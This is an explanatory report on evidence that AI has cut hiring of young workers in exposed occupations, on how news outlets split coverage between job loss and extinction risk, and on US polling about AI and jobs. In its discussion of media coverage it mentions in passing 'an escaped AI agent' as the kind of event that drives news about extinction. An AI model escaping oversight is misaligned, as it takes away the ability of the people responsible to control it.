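If AI has begun to affect employment, the clearest signs are among people looking for a first job. Total employment in the United States was still growing in the summer of 2026, but employers had cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for the work AI does best. Researchers have found a similar pattern in France and a weaker one in Canada. They disagree mainly about the cause, because higher interest rates, remote work and the end of the pandemic hiring boom all affected young office workers around the time AI arrived.

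### How researchers look for an effect

Payroll records don't show who would have been hired if AI didn't exist, so economists have to estimate it. They usually give each occupation a score for its exposure to AI and then combine the scores with employment records, a method Brookings describes in a review of the research.

The main American study relies mostly on exposure scores that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed at OpenAI. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. It scores 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks. If a bookkeeper has ten tasks, of which four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, the bookkeeper's exposure score is (4 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.6.

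This score doesn't distinguish a tool that helps a bookkeeper from one that replaces them. Anthropic publishes a different measure, based on what people ask Claude to do and whether they hand over the whole task or work through it with the model. That is more relevant to jobs, but it covers only Anthropic's users.

Researchers then compare employment in more and less exposed jobs before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession, cancels out. The table shows an imaginary economy of 2,000 workers, in which the percentages for young workers match those in the American study.

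| | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 100 | 89 | −11% |
| Young workers in other jobs | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Older workers | 1,800 | 1,908 | +6% |
| Everyone | 2,000 | 2,107 | +5% |

The first group would have grown to 110 workers if it had kept pace with the second. It has 89, which is 19% fewer, even though total employment rose by 5%.

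A gap like this doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap would also be 19% if the first group had stayed at 100 while the second grew to 124. The measure also counts people twice when they choose an occupation in the second group over one in the first. If ten young people become electricians instead of programmers, the first group falls from 100 to 90 and the second rises from 100 to 110, which opens an 18% gap although all ten have jobs.

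Another problem is that young people in exposed jobs may happen to work for companies that are doing badly for other reasons. Researchers can deal with this by comparing jobs within the same company, using an equation like this:

log E = a(firm, job group) + b(firm, month) + c(job group, month)

E is the number of young workers a firm is expected to have in a group of jobs with similar exposure. The term a is the firm's usual number in that group. The term b captures anything that changes all the firm's jobs by the same percentage that month, such as losing a big customer. The term c is the remaining change in exposed jobs across all firms. Including b removes the effect of a bad year at one company from c, but c can still include the effect of something other than AI that affects exposed jobs everywhere.

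### The American payroll study

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found no sign of widespread job loss in records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. They followed the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

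Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest, which produces the 19% gap in the example. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the decline.

The gap came from companies hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, not from layoffs. Since 2022, young workers in these jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them, and the drop was at least as large as among young workers in less exposed jobs.

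Brynjolfsson and colleagues' best evidence that AI is involved comes from the Claude data. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over to the model (automation). When the analysis included automation, collaborative use and total use together, only automation was associated with a significant decline for this age group. Their employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of automation, a typical difference between occupations. For workers in their forties, collaborative use was associated with slightly faster growth. An explanation based only on interest rates or remote work wouldn't predict this pattern.

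The decline was also sharpest in states where people use Claude most, at about 19% for the most exposed fifth of occupations. This is consistent with AI contributing to the decline, although those states may also have more technology companies and more remote work.

### How the estimate changed

The first version of the study, in August 2025, gave a 13% decline as its headline figure, and Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) raised this to 16% in November. Both figures allow for shocks to each firm, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19% figure, which is the simple gap. That simple gap widened by four percentage points in 11 months, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

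The firm-adjusted estimates became less reliable over the same period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran the August 2025 calculation in the new version's appendix, using the latest data and a better method of matching job titles to occupations. For the most exposed fifth of jobs, the decline shrank from about 11% to about 5%, which is small enough to be due to chance. For the next most exposed fifth, the decline persisted, at about 12%. With looser rules about which firms to include, both declines are statistically significant, at about 7% and 11%.

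Their decision to lead with the simple gap is defensible, since readers can check it with a calculator. But the choice moved attention to the larger number just as the more demanding estimate weakened. They acknowledge this in a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), writing that it "raises legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused and how well the results apply to the wider economy.

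There are good reasons to doubt that the figure applies to the whole country. ADP's clients in the study are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. By 2024, the latest year available for comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs had fallen about 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data. In the survey, the gap was only about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration, and part of it may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses.

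Young people appear to have fallen well behind in white-collar work exposed to AI, and nobody yet seems to have a good figure for the economy as a whole. Tucker (2026), a Census Bureau economist, found a consistent pattern by age and industry in government records, so the gap is unlikely to be just a peculiarity of ADP's clients.

### What other American data show

In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale looked for disruption across the whole American labour market. They measured the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix of jobs. If three occupations employ 50, 30 and 20% of workers and later employ 46, 32 and 22%, that share is 4%, because 4% of workers would have to move back to the first occupation. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix had changed only slightly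 faster than it did when computers and the internet were spreading, and some of the change had begun before the release.

This result is compatible with a real problem for young people. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in exposed jobs in 2022. A 19% shortfall in those exposed jobs comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Measures that cover everyone, including the national unemployment rate, could easily fail to show it.

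In a study published in March 2026, Anthropic's economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory looked directly at entry into exposed jobs. According to Digital Applied (2026), they found only a small and statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between exposed and other workers, but people aged 22 to 25 were 14% less likely to move into exposed jobs than before. They call this second result only marginally significant, so chance could fairly easily have produced it. It matters mainly because it agrees with the ADP study while using different data. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the answer, although a finding that its product may be shutting young people out of work does not favor the company.

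Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salary trends by age or exposure to AI. An analysis of median hourly pay across US occupations, reposted by EACCNY, a transatlantic business association, found that the risk of replacement by AI had no significant effect on wage growth since 2019. This doesn't show that demand for workers is healthy, because employers rarely cut salaries, and a company that wants fewer juniors can offer the usual starting salary to fewer people. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which are largest in some of the most exposed occupations.

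The flat pay is slight evidence against one alternative explanation, that young people are avoiding careers exposed to AI because they expect AI to ruin them. If companies were struggling to find recruits, starting salaries in those careers should have risen, but young people's starting salaries show no clear relationship with exposure.

### France, Denmark and Canada

Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, reaches conclusions much like the American ones. Researchers from the bank and the business school HEC Paris used administrative records of people starting and leaving permanent jobs between January 2019 and March 2026. They had a language model score each occupation's tasks for exposure to AI, taking into account the expertise, physical presence and human contact involved. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, permanent hires of people aged 21 to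 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations after November 2022, compared with 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the most exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and business analysts.

Departures fell too, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least, so employment may have fallen much less than hiring. Suppose 1,000 young people work in an exposed occupation, and each year 200 leave and employers hire 200 replacements. If departures fall by 23% to 154 and hires by 28% to 144, employment shrinks by ten people a year, or 1%. The French figures could therefore reflect fewer people starting and leaving jobs more than a drop in the number of jobs. Companies that report using AI intensively don't have significantly different total employment from other companies.

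A job market in which few people change jobs is still bad for those who don't have one. Low hiring and low turnover may also reinforce each other, because employers need fewer recruits when people stay in their jobs, and people stay when they see few openings elsewhere.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025), the best-known study of people who use AI, found almost no effect on their earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. It surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. It then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who hadn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't. The results ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Users said chatbots saved them roughly 3% of their time.

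Humlum and Vestergaard measured actual use of AI rather than scoring what it might do, which is a major advantage. But their records end in 2024, before companies had agents that could complete long tasks, and their survey covered people who already had jobs. If AI's main effect is to reduce hiring, a survey of employees is a poor way to detect it.

Canada provides the most evidence that something other than AI is hurting young people's job prospects. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reports that a Statistics Canada study published in November found young people were struggling to get hired, but not necessarily because of AI. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. An earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally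 grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of exposure.

Royer and Tapp found in *The Weakest Link* (2026) that the weakness is concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate had passed 20% by mid-2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants, where a language model can do little of the work. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job-listing site's research arm, found that Canadian vacancies in occupations exposed to AI were still weaker than before the pandemic, but had moved more like other vacancies since mid-2023.

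Yet the Bank of Canada found that it had become harder for unemployed people to find work in highly exposed jobs than in less exposed ones. Workers in both groups continued to leave or lose their jobs at about the same rate. The United States shows the same combination of weak hiring and normal departures. The bank measures the change from 2019, though, so part of it may have come before AI. Canada's general economic weakness explains why so many young people are out of work, but it can't by itself explain why exposed jobs became harder to get than others.

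### The rival explanations

Fortune reports that critics responded to the first ADP study almost immediately, and that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since tested this and several other explanations. The table gives their estimates of how far employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth, among 22- to 25-year-olds at firms the researchers could follow from 2018.

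| What the estimate allows for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Working from home | 15 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The likely range runs from the exposed jobs trailing by 19 points to leading by 3 points.

**Interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make companies postpone expansion and hire less. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates include construction jobs, which have little exposure to AI, so adjusting for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked. However, this adjustment measures sensitivity using earlier rate rises, which mostly affected industries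 that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected technology companies that depended on cheap borrowing.

**Over-hiring after the pandemic.** Technology companies hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and cut back later. This can explain some famous layoffs but not the whole gap, which hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded and is only slightly smaller when technology firms are. INSEE (2026), France's statistics office, reports that programming employment has turned down over two years in both France and the United States, while the value of the industry's output has kept rising. If customers were buying less software, output should have weakened too. Companies shedding surplus staff from 2021 could produce the same pattern without AI, though this explanation becomes less plausible each year.

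**The decline began before ChatGPT.** Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well early in the pandemic, because people could do them from home. Young people's employment in them, compared with the least exposed occupations, rose by about 13 percentage points to a peak in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The other 17 came afterwards, so a simple return to normal doesn't explain them. But ChatGPT can't have started a decline that began in 2020, and whatever caused the first part of the fall may also have caused some of the second.

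**Remote work.** *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home makes companies less willing to hire young people, who are harder to train at a distance. Jobs that people can do from home are often the ones AI can help with, so the two effects are easy to confuse. Using online profiles and job adverts, Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that AI's apparent effect shrank considerably once they allowed for remote work. In the ADP data, the effect shrinks only a little and also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Because the two results come from different data, neither clearly overrides the other.

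**Education.** Allowing for degrees halves the estimated gap, which is the most serious difficulty for the claim that AI caused it. Graduates' jobs may be doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI, perhaps because the pandemic disrupted the education of people who are now 22 to 25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that language models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so removing the effect of degrees may also remove part of the effect of AI. Both explanations are reasonable, and the data don't separate them.

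Among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed. The difference extended to workers up to age 30. Problems with graduates' education can't explain this difference.

**A general freeze in hiring.** Since 2022 American companies have both hired and dismissed fewer people. A freeze hurts newcomers most, and many people enter exposed occupations at 22 or later, after university, so the group that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied depends heavily on new hiring. They found a similar split among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the age of entry differs much less between occupations. But the younger sample is small and its results vary widely.

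No single alternative to AI explains the American gap, but several together might explain much of it. I think AI probably explains a meaningful part, mainly because of the link with automation and because the gap kept growing after the other shocks had faded. The data are also consistent with AI explaining only a small part.

### Companies that use AI

Comparing companies that use AI with those that don't may seem a more direct test. *L’IA détruit des emplois?* (2026), from the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, promotes a study in which companies that use AI intensively were adding staff, including in entry-level jobs. Statistics Canada found that almost 90% of companies that adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*.

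These results are reassuring about the companies but less so about the economy as a whole. A growing company has more money to spend on AI and more reason to hire, so AI use and hiring can rise together even if AI creates no jobs. Companies that adopt AI may also win customers from rivals, which then hire fewer people. And a company can stop recruiting because it expects to use AI next year, but a survey would record it as a company without AI that had cut its hiring.

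### Call centres

AI should affect customer service jobs early, since chatbots already answer many of the questions that people used to answer. In the ADP records, employment of young customer service representatives in the United States has fallen since ChatGPT's release, while employment of older ones has held steady or grown, according to a review by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University. Chatbots may be taking the simple questions that companies used to give beginners, but payroll records don't show which questions chatbots or employees answer.

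In the Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, the outsourcing industry continued to grow after ChatGPT's release. Chatbots could still have replaced some workers, because the industry also does other office work, which may account for the growth. A company trying to cut costs might also close a call centre in Ohio, give the easy questions to a chatbot and send the hard ones to Manila, which would reduce employment in America and raise it in the Philippines.

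If that is happening, the Philippine growth would last only while there were jobs left to move and questions that chatbots couldn't answer. A fall in Philippine employment while customers were still making as many enquiries would be much stronger evidence that chatbots were replacing workers than a fall in rich countries, where these jobs have been moving offshore for decades.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

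A company's claim that AI allowed it to cut jobs proves little. The payments company Block credited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs, but it still had just under 6,000 employees afterwards, over 50% more than the roughly 3,800 it had at the end of 2019. AI may have let Block manage with 6,000 people, as Jack Dorsey, who runs the company, says, or Block may never have needed the other 4,000. The announcement doesn't show which is true, because nobody knows how many people Block would have employed without AI.

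Dorsey doesn't know either, and executives have reasons to attribute job cuts to AI. Investors are likely to think better of a company that is ahead in technology than of one correcting its own mistakes. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, notes that companies sometimes use AI as a cover for redundancies made for other reasons.

Better evidence would come from comparing Block with payments companies that expanded as much in the pandemic but used AI less. It would also help to know whether Block's products kept improving with 40% fewer people, and whether it quietly rehired.

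Layoff announcements would also miss most of AI's effect on employment if it mainly reduces hiring. The American, French and Canadian data all show weak recruitment without a matching rise in departures. Employers in the United States lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, so even a cut as large as Block's barely changes the national figures.

Records of unemployment claims avoid some of these problems, because they count people who lost jobs and don't depend on what a chief executive says. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study of Californian claims by Benjamin Hyman and colleagues, which found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees. The damage may therefore not stay confined to hiring.

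### What would settle the question

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data would cover every worker in the country, be updated often, and include each person's age and occupation. Researchers would also need to know when each company began using AI and for which tasks. Denmark's linked records come closest to this of any data used in the studies here. Repeating Humlum and Vestergaard's work with data for 2025 to 2028 would show whether agents have had effects on employment that chatbots didn't.

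Several explanations predict the same thing while hiring is weak, so telling them apart will require data that run through a recovery. The data should also follow the same people long enough to show whether those who missed a first job at 23 have caught up by 30.

| Result | What it would count against |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring recovers, companies use more AI, and young people in exposed jobs catch up | The view that AI is shutting young people out |
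| Hiring recovers in most jobs but not in exposed ones | The view that interest rates or a general freeze explain the gap |
| The gap disappears among workers with similar education | The view that AI is the main cause, unless AI affects those workers equally |
| The gap widens among workers with similar education and equally remote jobs | The view that education or remote work is the main cause |
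| Companies that gain access to AI by chance hire as many juniors as similar companies without it | The view that AI directly replaces juniors |
| Experienced workers in exposed jobs begin to fall behind too | The view that AI only makes it harder to get started |

Dario Amodei's forecast is easier to check. US unemployment was 4.2% in June, and the bottom of his range is 10%. In a labour force of around 170 million, reaching 10% by May 2030 would take nearly 10 million more unemployed people, an average increase of about 210,000 a month. A few years of weak graduate hiring could be serious for the people affected but still raise unemployment by far less.

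## Which AI risks the news covers

In the best available count, which covers 2022 to 2024, about a quarter of news articles on AI's harms mentioned economic risks and about one in 14 mentioned existential risks. People who say that talk of extinction crowds out talk of job loss usually assume the opposite, that extinction gets more coverage. The count ended almost two years before Coxon's resignation, and nobody appears to have published one covering the weeks after it.

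### The count for 2022 to 2024

For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 terms such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". They kept only national news outlets with a political rating and retrieved 42,853 English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out the articles that described effects of AI and summarised each harm in a sentence. This produced 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles in 27 countries.

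Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these harms into categories by hand, and GPT-4o sorted the rest. The table shows the share of the 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm of each kind. Many articles reported several.

| Type of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Societal (all) | 50.6% | The two types below, plus harm to elections and journalism |
| Societal: economic | 25.3% | Job losses, unstable financial markets |
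| Societal: deception and manipulation | 18.5% | Fraud, fake news |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse imagery, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.2% | Extinction, loss of control over AI |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Energy and water use |

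Economic risks therefore appeared in about 3.5 times as many articles as existential risks (roughly 4,130 against 1,180). The gap for jobs alone must be somewhat smaller, because the economic category includes financial markets. Most news about AI reported no harm. Of all the articles the researchers retrieved, about 10% mentioned economic risks and about 3% mentioned existential risks.

GPT-4o was not very good at the sorting, averaging 0.60 across all the categories, where 1 means it found every case and mislabelled none. It scored better on existential risks, at 0.84, finding 36 of the 38 cases the researchers had identified but wrongly adding about 12 others. That higher score is surprising, because the published instructions define existential risk as unequal access to AI, a definition apparently copied by mistake from the ethics category. The model probably went by the category's name.

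The hand-sorted sample offers a check that doesn't depend on the model's labels. It contains 140 economic harms and 38 existential ones, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. With so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6 to 5.3, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap.

### Differences by region and politics

Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of articles in Europe and the Middle East and 6.7% in North America, and were least common in Africa. Societal risks were the most common type in every region, from 43.0% of articles in the Middle East to 55.6% in Africa. Allaham and colleagues don't give regional figures for economic risks alone, so their figures can't be used to compare coverage of job loss and extinction in each region.

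Right-wing outlets reported existential risks slightly more often than left-wing ones, in 9.1% of articles against 6.8%. The share was higher in right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, where existential risks appeared in 23.1% of articles and societal risks in 61.5%. Those percentages match three and eight articles out of 13, so they may come from a very small sample.

### Why the second count can't compare jobs with extinction

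In July 2025, the same researchers published another count, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which covered 12,385 articles from six countries over the same period. They used categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o was much more accurate this time, scoring 0.90 on a hand-sorted sample of 300 harms.

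| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental risks | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 7,983 | 37% | 20% |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 37% | 19% |
| India | 1,255 | 29% | 15% |
| Australia | 561 | 35% | 14% |
| Israel | 266 | 25% | 21% |
| South Africa | 206 | 45% | 18% |

The last column, "system safety", covers extinction, but also AI that is unreliable, AI whose decisions nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. A chatbot that gives a patient the wrong dose would count, but a story about terrorists using AI to build a weapon that kills everyone would probably count as misuse instead. In this category, left-wing American outlets mostly wrote about weaknesses such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while right-wing outlets wrote about extinction and loss of control. The first study drew on much the same American press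 and found existential risks in under 7% of North American articles. Most of the 20.0% for system safety in the United States is therefore probably about other risks, and jobs (37.3%) probably led extinction by more than two to one.

The other column includes data centres' energy use, weak regulation and the race between AI companies, so it doesn't measure jobs either. Coxon's complaint about competitive pressure could count as a socioeconomic risk, although he feared extinction.

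The two studies' different categories also explain an apparent contradiction between them. In the first, right-wing outlets in North America reported societal risks more often than other outlets, in 58.8% of articles. In the second, right-wing American outlets reported socioeconomic risks least often, in 25.7% of articles, compared with 40.2% at outlets just right of centre. The first study counts political manipulation as a societal risk, while the second counts it as misuse. Right-wing outlets wrote a lot about manipulation, including fears that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda".

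### Where the underclass and loss of meaning appear

Neither study has a category for a permanent underclass or for loss of meaning. The table shows where stories about each concern would probably go.

| Concern | First study | Second study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job displacement | Economic | Socioeconomic: inequality and worse jobs |
| Permanent underclass | Economic, ethical, or concentration of power | Socioeconomic: concentrated power, or inequality and worse jobs |
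| Loss of meaning | Cognitive: loss of human qualities | Socioeconomic: devaluation of human effort; or human-computer interaction: loss of agency |
| Extinction or loss of control | Existential | System safety, or misuse |

In the first study's hand-sorted sample, 22 of the 1,060 harms concerned concentration of power and 28 were ethical risks, such as unequal access to AI. GPT-4o correctly identified only about a quarter of the concentration-of-power harms, so the researchers left that category out of their main results. Some of the 140 economic harms may also come from stories about an underclass. But the phrase "permanent underclass" spread mainly after October 2024, so these counts would miss most of the coverage that used it.

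Loss of meaning probably received less attention than extinction. The hand-sorted sample has 27 harms involving the loss of human qualities, but these include less creative art and shallower relationships, which have little to do with living without work. The second study's definition of lost agency is closer to loss of meaning, because it includes people "losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life trajectory". Lost agency belongs to the least-covered category, which appeared in about 9% of articles and also includes trusting a chatbot too much.

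### What these counts miss

The researchers could retrieve only about 26% of the articles they had selected for the first study and 18% for the second. Many of the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. Forbes, Fortune, Business Insider and CNBC supplied 30% of the American articles in the second study. Business outlets probably write more about jobs than other outlets do, so the samples may exaggerate how much more coverage economic risks got than other risks. Both studies also exclude articles in other languages, and neither covers Latin America.

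A count of articles also ignores how prominently each one covers a risk. A report on a bank's profits with one sentence about job cuts counts as much as AFP's *Doomsday tech* (2026), a September explainer entirely about whether AI could kill everyone. If job losses are more often mentioned only in passing, the ratio of 3.5 to 1 overstates how much attention they got.

One way to reduce this problem is to look only at the passages about AI, as Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) did in *Method, Mind, and Morality* with 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024. They kept the text within two sentences of an AI-related term, an average of 84 words out of 789. They studied how people make sense of AI and did not rank its dangers. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to speed up or slow down AI development, and someone could want to slow it down because of either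 jobs or extinction.

An average over 34 months can also hide a short surge. Suppose existential risks appeared in 30% of articles for two months in spring 2023, around the time of the pause letter and the extinction statement, and in about 5.8% in the other 32 months. If the number of articles was the same every month, the average would still be 7.2%. The critics' claim could therefore hold for those two months but not for the whole period.

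### How newspapers describe AI's future

Other researchers have studied tone instead of counting risks. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) analyses three leading American dailies and finds mostly cautious coverage that concentrates on everyday uses and current effects rather than speculative futures. This fits the low share of existential risk in the counts, although a newspaper can also report a frightening forecast cautiously. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers.

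*Less hype, more drama*, from the University of Manchester, describes João Magalhães and Rik Smit's study of AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that journalists presented AI's arrival as inevitable but its direction as undecided. They call this a "mediated technological drama", in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI and journalists take part in the story they tell. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. Such comparisons can bring existential fear into articles about other subjects, and a count of articles by subject can easily miss it.

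Magalhães thinks that treating AI as inevitable benefits technology companies, and that newspapers should have given more space to people who want to resist it. The criticism also applies to coverage of jobs, since a reporter can write that AI will replace office workers without asking whether employers have a choice.

### Coverage in the first half of 2026

CARMA, a media-monitoring firm that sells advice on corporate reputations, analysed 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026 for *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026). Job losses were the largest source of distrust in the coverage, at 20%, followed by misinformation at 19% and cybercrime at 18%. AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight accounted for 13%.

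This doesn't show that the gap between jobs and extinction had narrowed since 2024. A lack of human oversight could mean a superintelligence that nobody can stop, or software that rejects loan applications without anyone checking. In a separate list of objections to AI, ethical concerns came first at 32% and job losses second at 13%, while extinction was not listed.

Sanchis also reports that loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, before cybercrime, misinformation and other more immediate dangers overtook it. This is some further evidence that talk of losing control declined before Coxon's resignation.

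CARMA tracks 16 common stories about AI each month and counts "AI will replace you" separately from "AI as an existential threat". The report charts both but gives no figures for either. Neither was among the four leading stories of the half-year, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the AI arms race.

Chief executives and other senior managers made up 55% of the main commentators on AI, according to the firm's figures. Regulators made up 22%, academics 14% and trade unions 1%. So although job losses featured prominently, readers heard very little from people who represent workers.

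### September 2026

Observers agree that extinction received an unusual amount of coverage after Coxon resigned. Four days later, Hindustan Times' *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026) described worries about the end of civilisation boiling over at work and at dinner. The American radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026), to what it called a "feverish debate". Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of spending weeks falsely telling people that software was about to kill everyone. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complained more mildly that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

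None of these accounts includes a count of stories about jobs, so they can't show whether such stories became rarer. People also tend to notice the coverage that annoys them. Truthdig's *About That ‘AI Job Apocalypse’* makes the opposite complaint, that the press exaggerates AI's threat to jobs. It points out that layoffs are so common that reporters can always find someone who has just lost a job, even in a good economy.

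That steady supply may help explain why economic risks led in the earlier counts. Extinction hasn't happened, so reporters have no victims to interview and need an event to write about, such as a resignation, an open letter or an escaped AI agent. I expect coverage of extinction to come in bursts and coverage of jobs to be more even, so any count would depend heavily on the months it included.

### A count that would test crowding out

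No published count of AI news stories from the autumn of 2026 appears to separate those about job loss from those about extinction. Making one would not be very hard. Researchers could collect AI stories published from June to December 2026 by a fixed list of outlets, including those behind paywalls. They would need to label job displacement, the underclass, loss of meaning and extinction separately, and record whether each was the main subject or a passing mention. If a model assigns the labels, people should check a sample from every month, because a model that is accurate in ordinary weeks might do worse during a surge in coverage.

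The researchers should then compare numbers of stories as well as shares. The table shows an invented example.

| Stories per week | Before the surge | Surge without crowding out | Surge with crowding out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mainly about extinction | 14 | 300 | 300 |
| Mainly about jobs | 50 | 55 | 25 |
| About other AI risks | 136 | 145 | 145 |
| Total | 200 | 500 | 470 |
| Jobs as a share of the total | 25% | 11% | 5% |

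The share of stories about jobs falls sharply in both surges, but the number of them rises in the first and falls in the second. That drop in number might have a cause other than the surge, such as a week without major layoffs, so researchers would need to account for how much employment news there was to report.

Bylines would help show whether a surge in stories about extinction reduces coverage of jobs. If reporters who normally cover AI and work switched to extinction in September while their colleagues kept writing about jobs at the usual rate, the surge would be the likely reason for a drop in job stories. It would also help to follow the same outlets for several months, because an editor who assigns more reporters to AI during a surge may get more stories about jobs once it passes.

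GDELT and Media Cloud, an open archive of online news, could provide lists of articles for much of this work. Simple keyword counts would be less reliable, since "extinction" also appears in stories about wildlife. Google Trends data would be quicker to get, but it shows what people search for, not what newspapers publish, and someone who searches for "AI jobs" may be looking for a job in AI.

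## What the public fears, and whether one fear displaces another

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and in several polls most also think it could destroy humanity. Very few voters rank AI among the issues that matter most to them. In the best experiments so far, reading about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about the harms AI is already causing. These results are evidence against one version of the claim that one fear displaces another, but they don't test other versions.

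### How many people expect AI to take jobs

In June 2026, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs, or not much difference in the United States over the next 20 years. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% said fewer, up from 64% in 2024, and 5% said more. Another 14% chose "not sure" (Pew Research Center, 2026).

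In a CBS News poll of 2,064 adults in May, 65% expected fewer jobs and 18% expected more (CBS News, 2026). The poll set no time limit. It also offered no "not sure" option, so some people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have guessed.

Americans are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs nationally than to worry about jobs in their own household. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In a June poll of 4,531 adults, reported in Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), 53% worried about their own job or that of someone they live with. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March poll of 1,397 adults that asked about both the job market and people's own jobs.

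| Whose jobs | Poll | Share expecting or fearing losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US jobs, over ten years | Gallup, 2026 | 79% |
| US jobs, over 20 years | Pew, June 2026 | 71% |
| Job opportunities in general | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 70% |
| A job in the household | Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | 53% |
| The respondent's own job (workers only) | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | 30% |

People may simply find it easier to imagine others losing their jobs. But the answers are also consistent with the payroll evidence. If AI mainly reduces hiring, someone who already has a job can be right both to feel fairly safe and to expect fewer openings.

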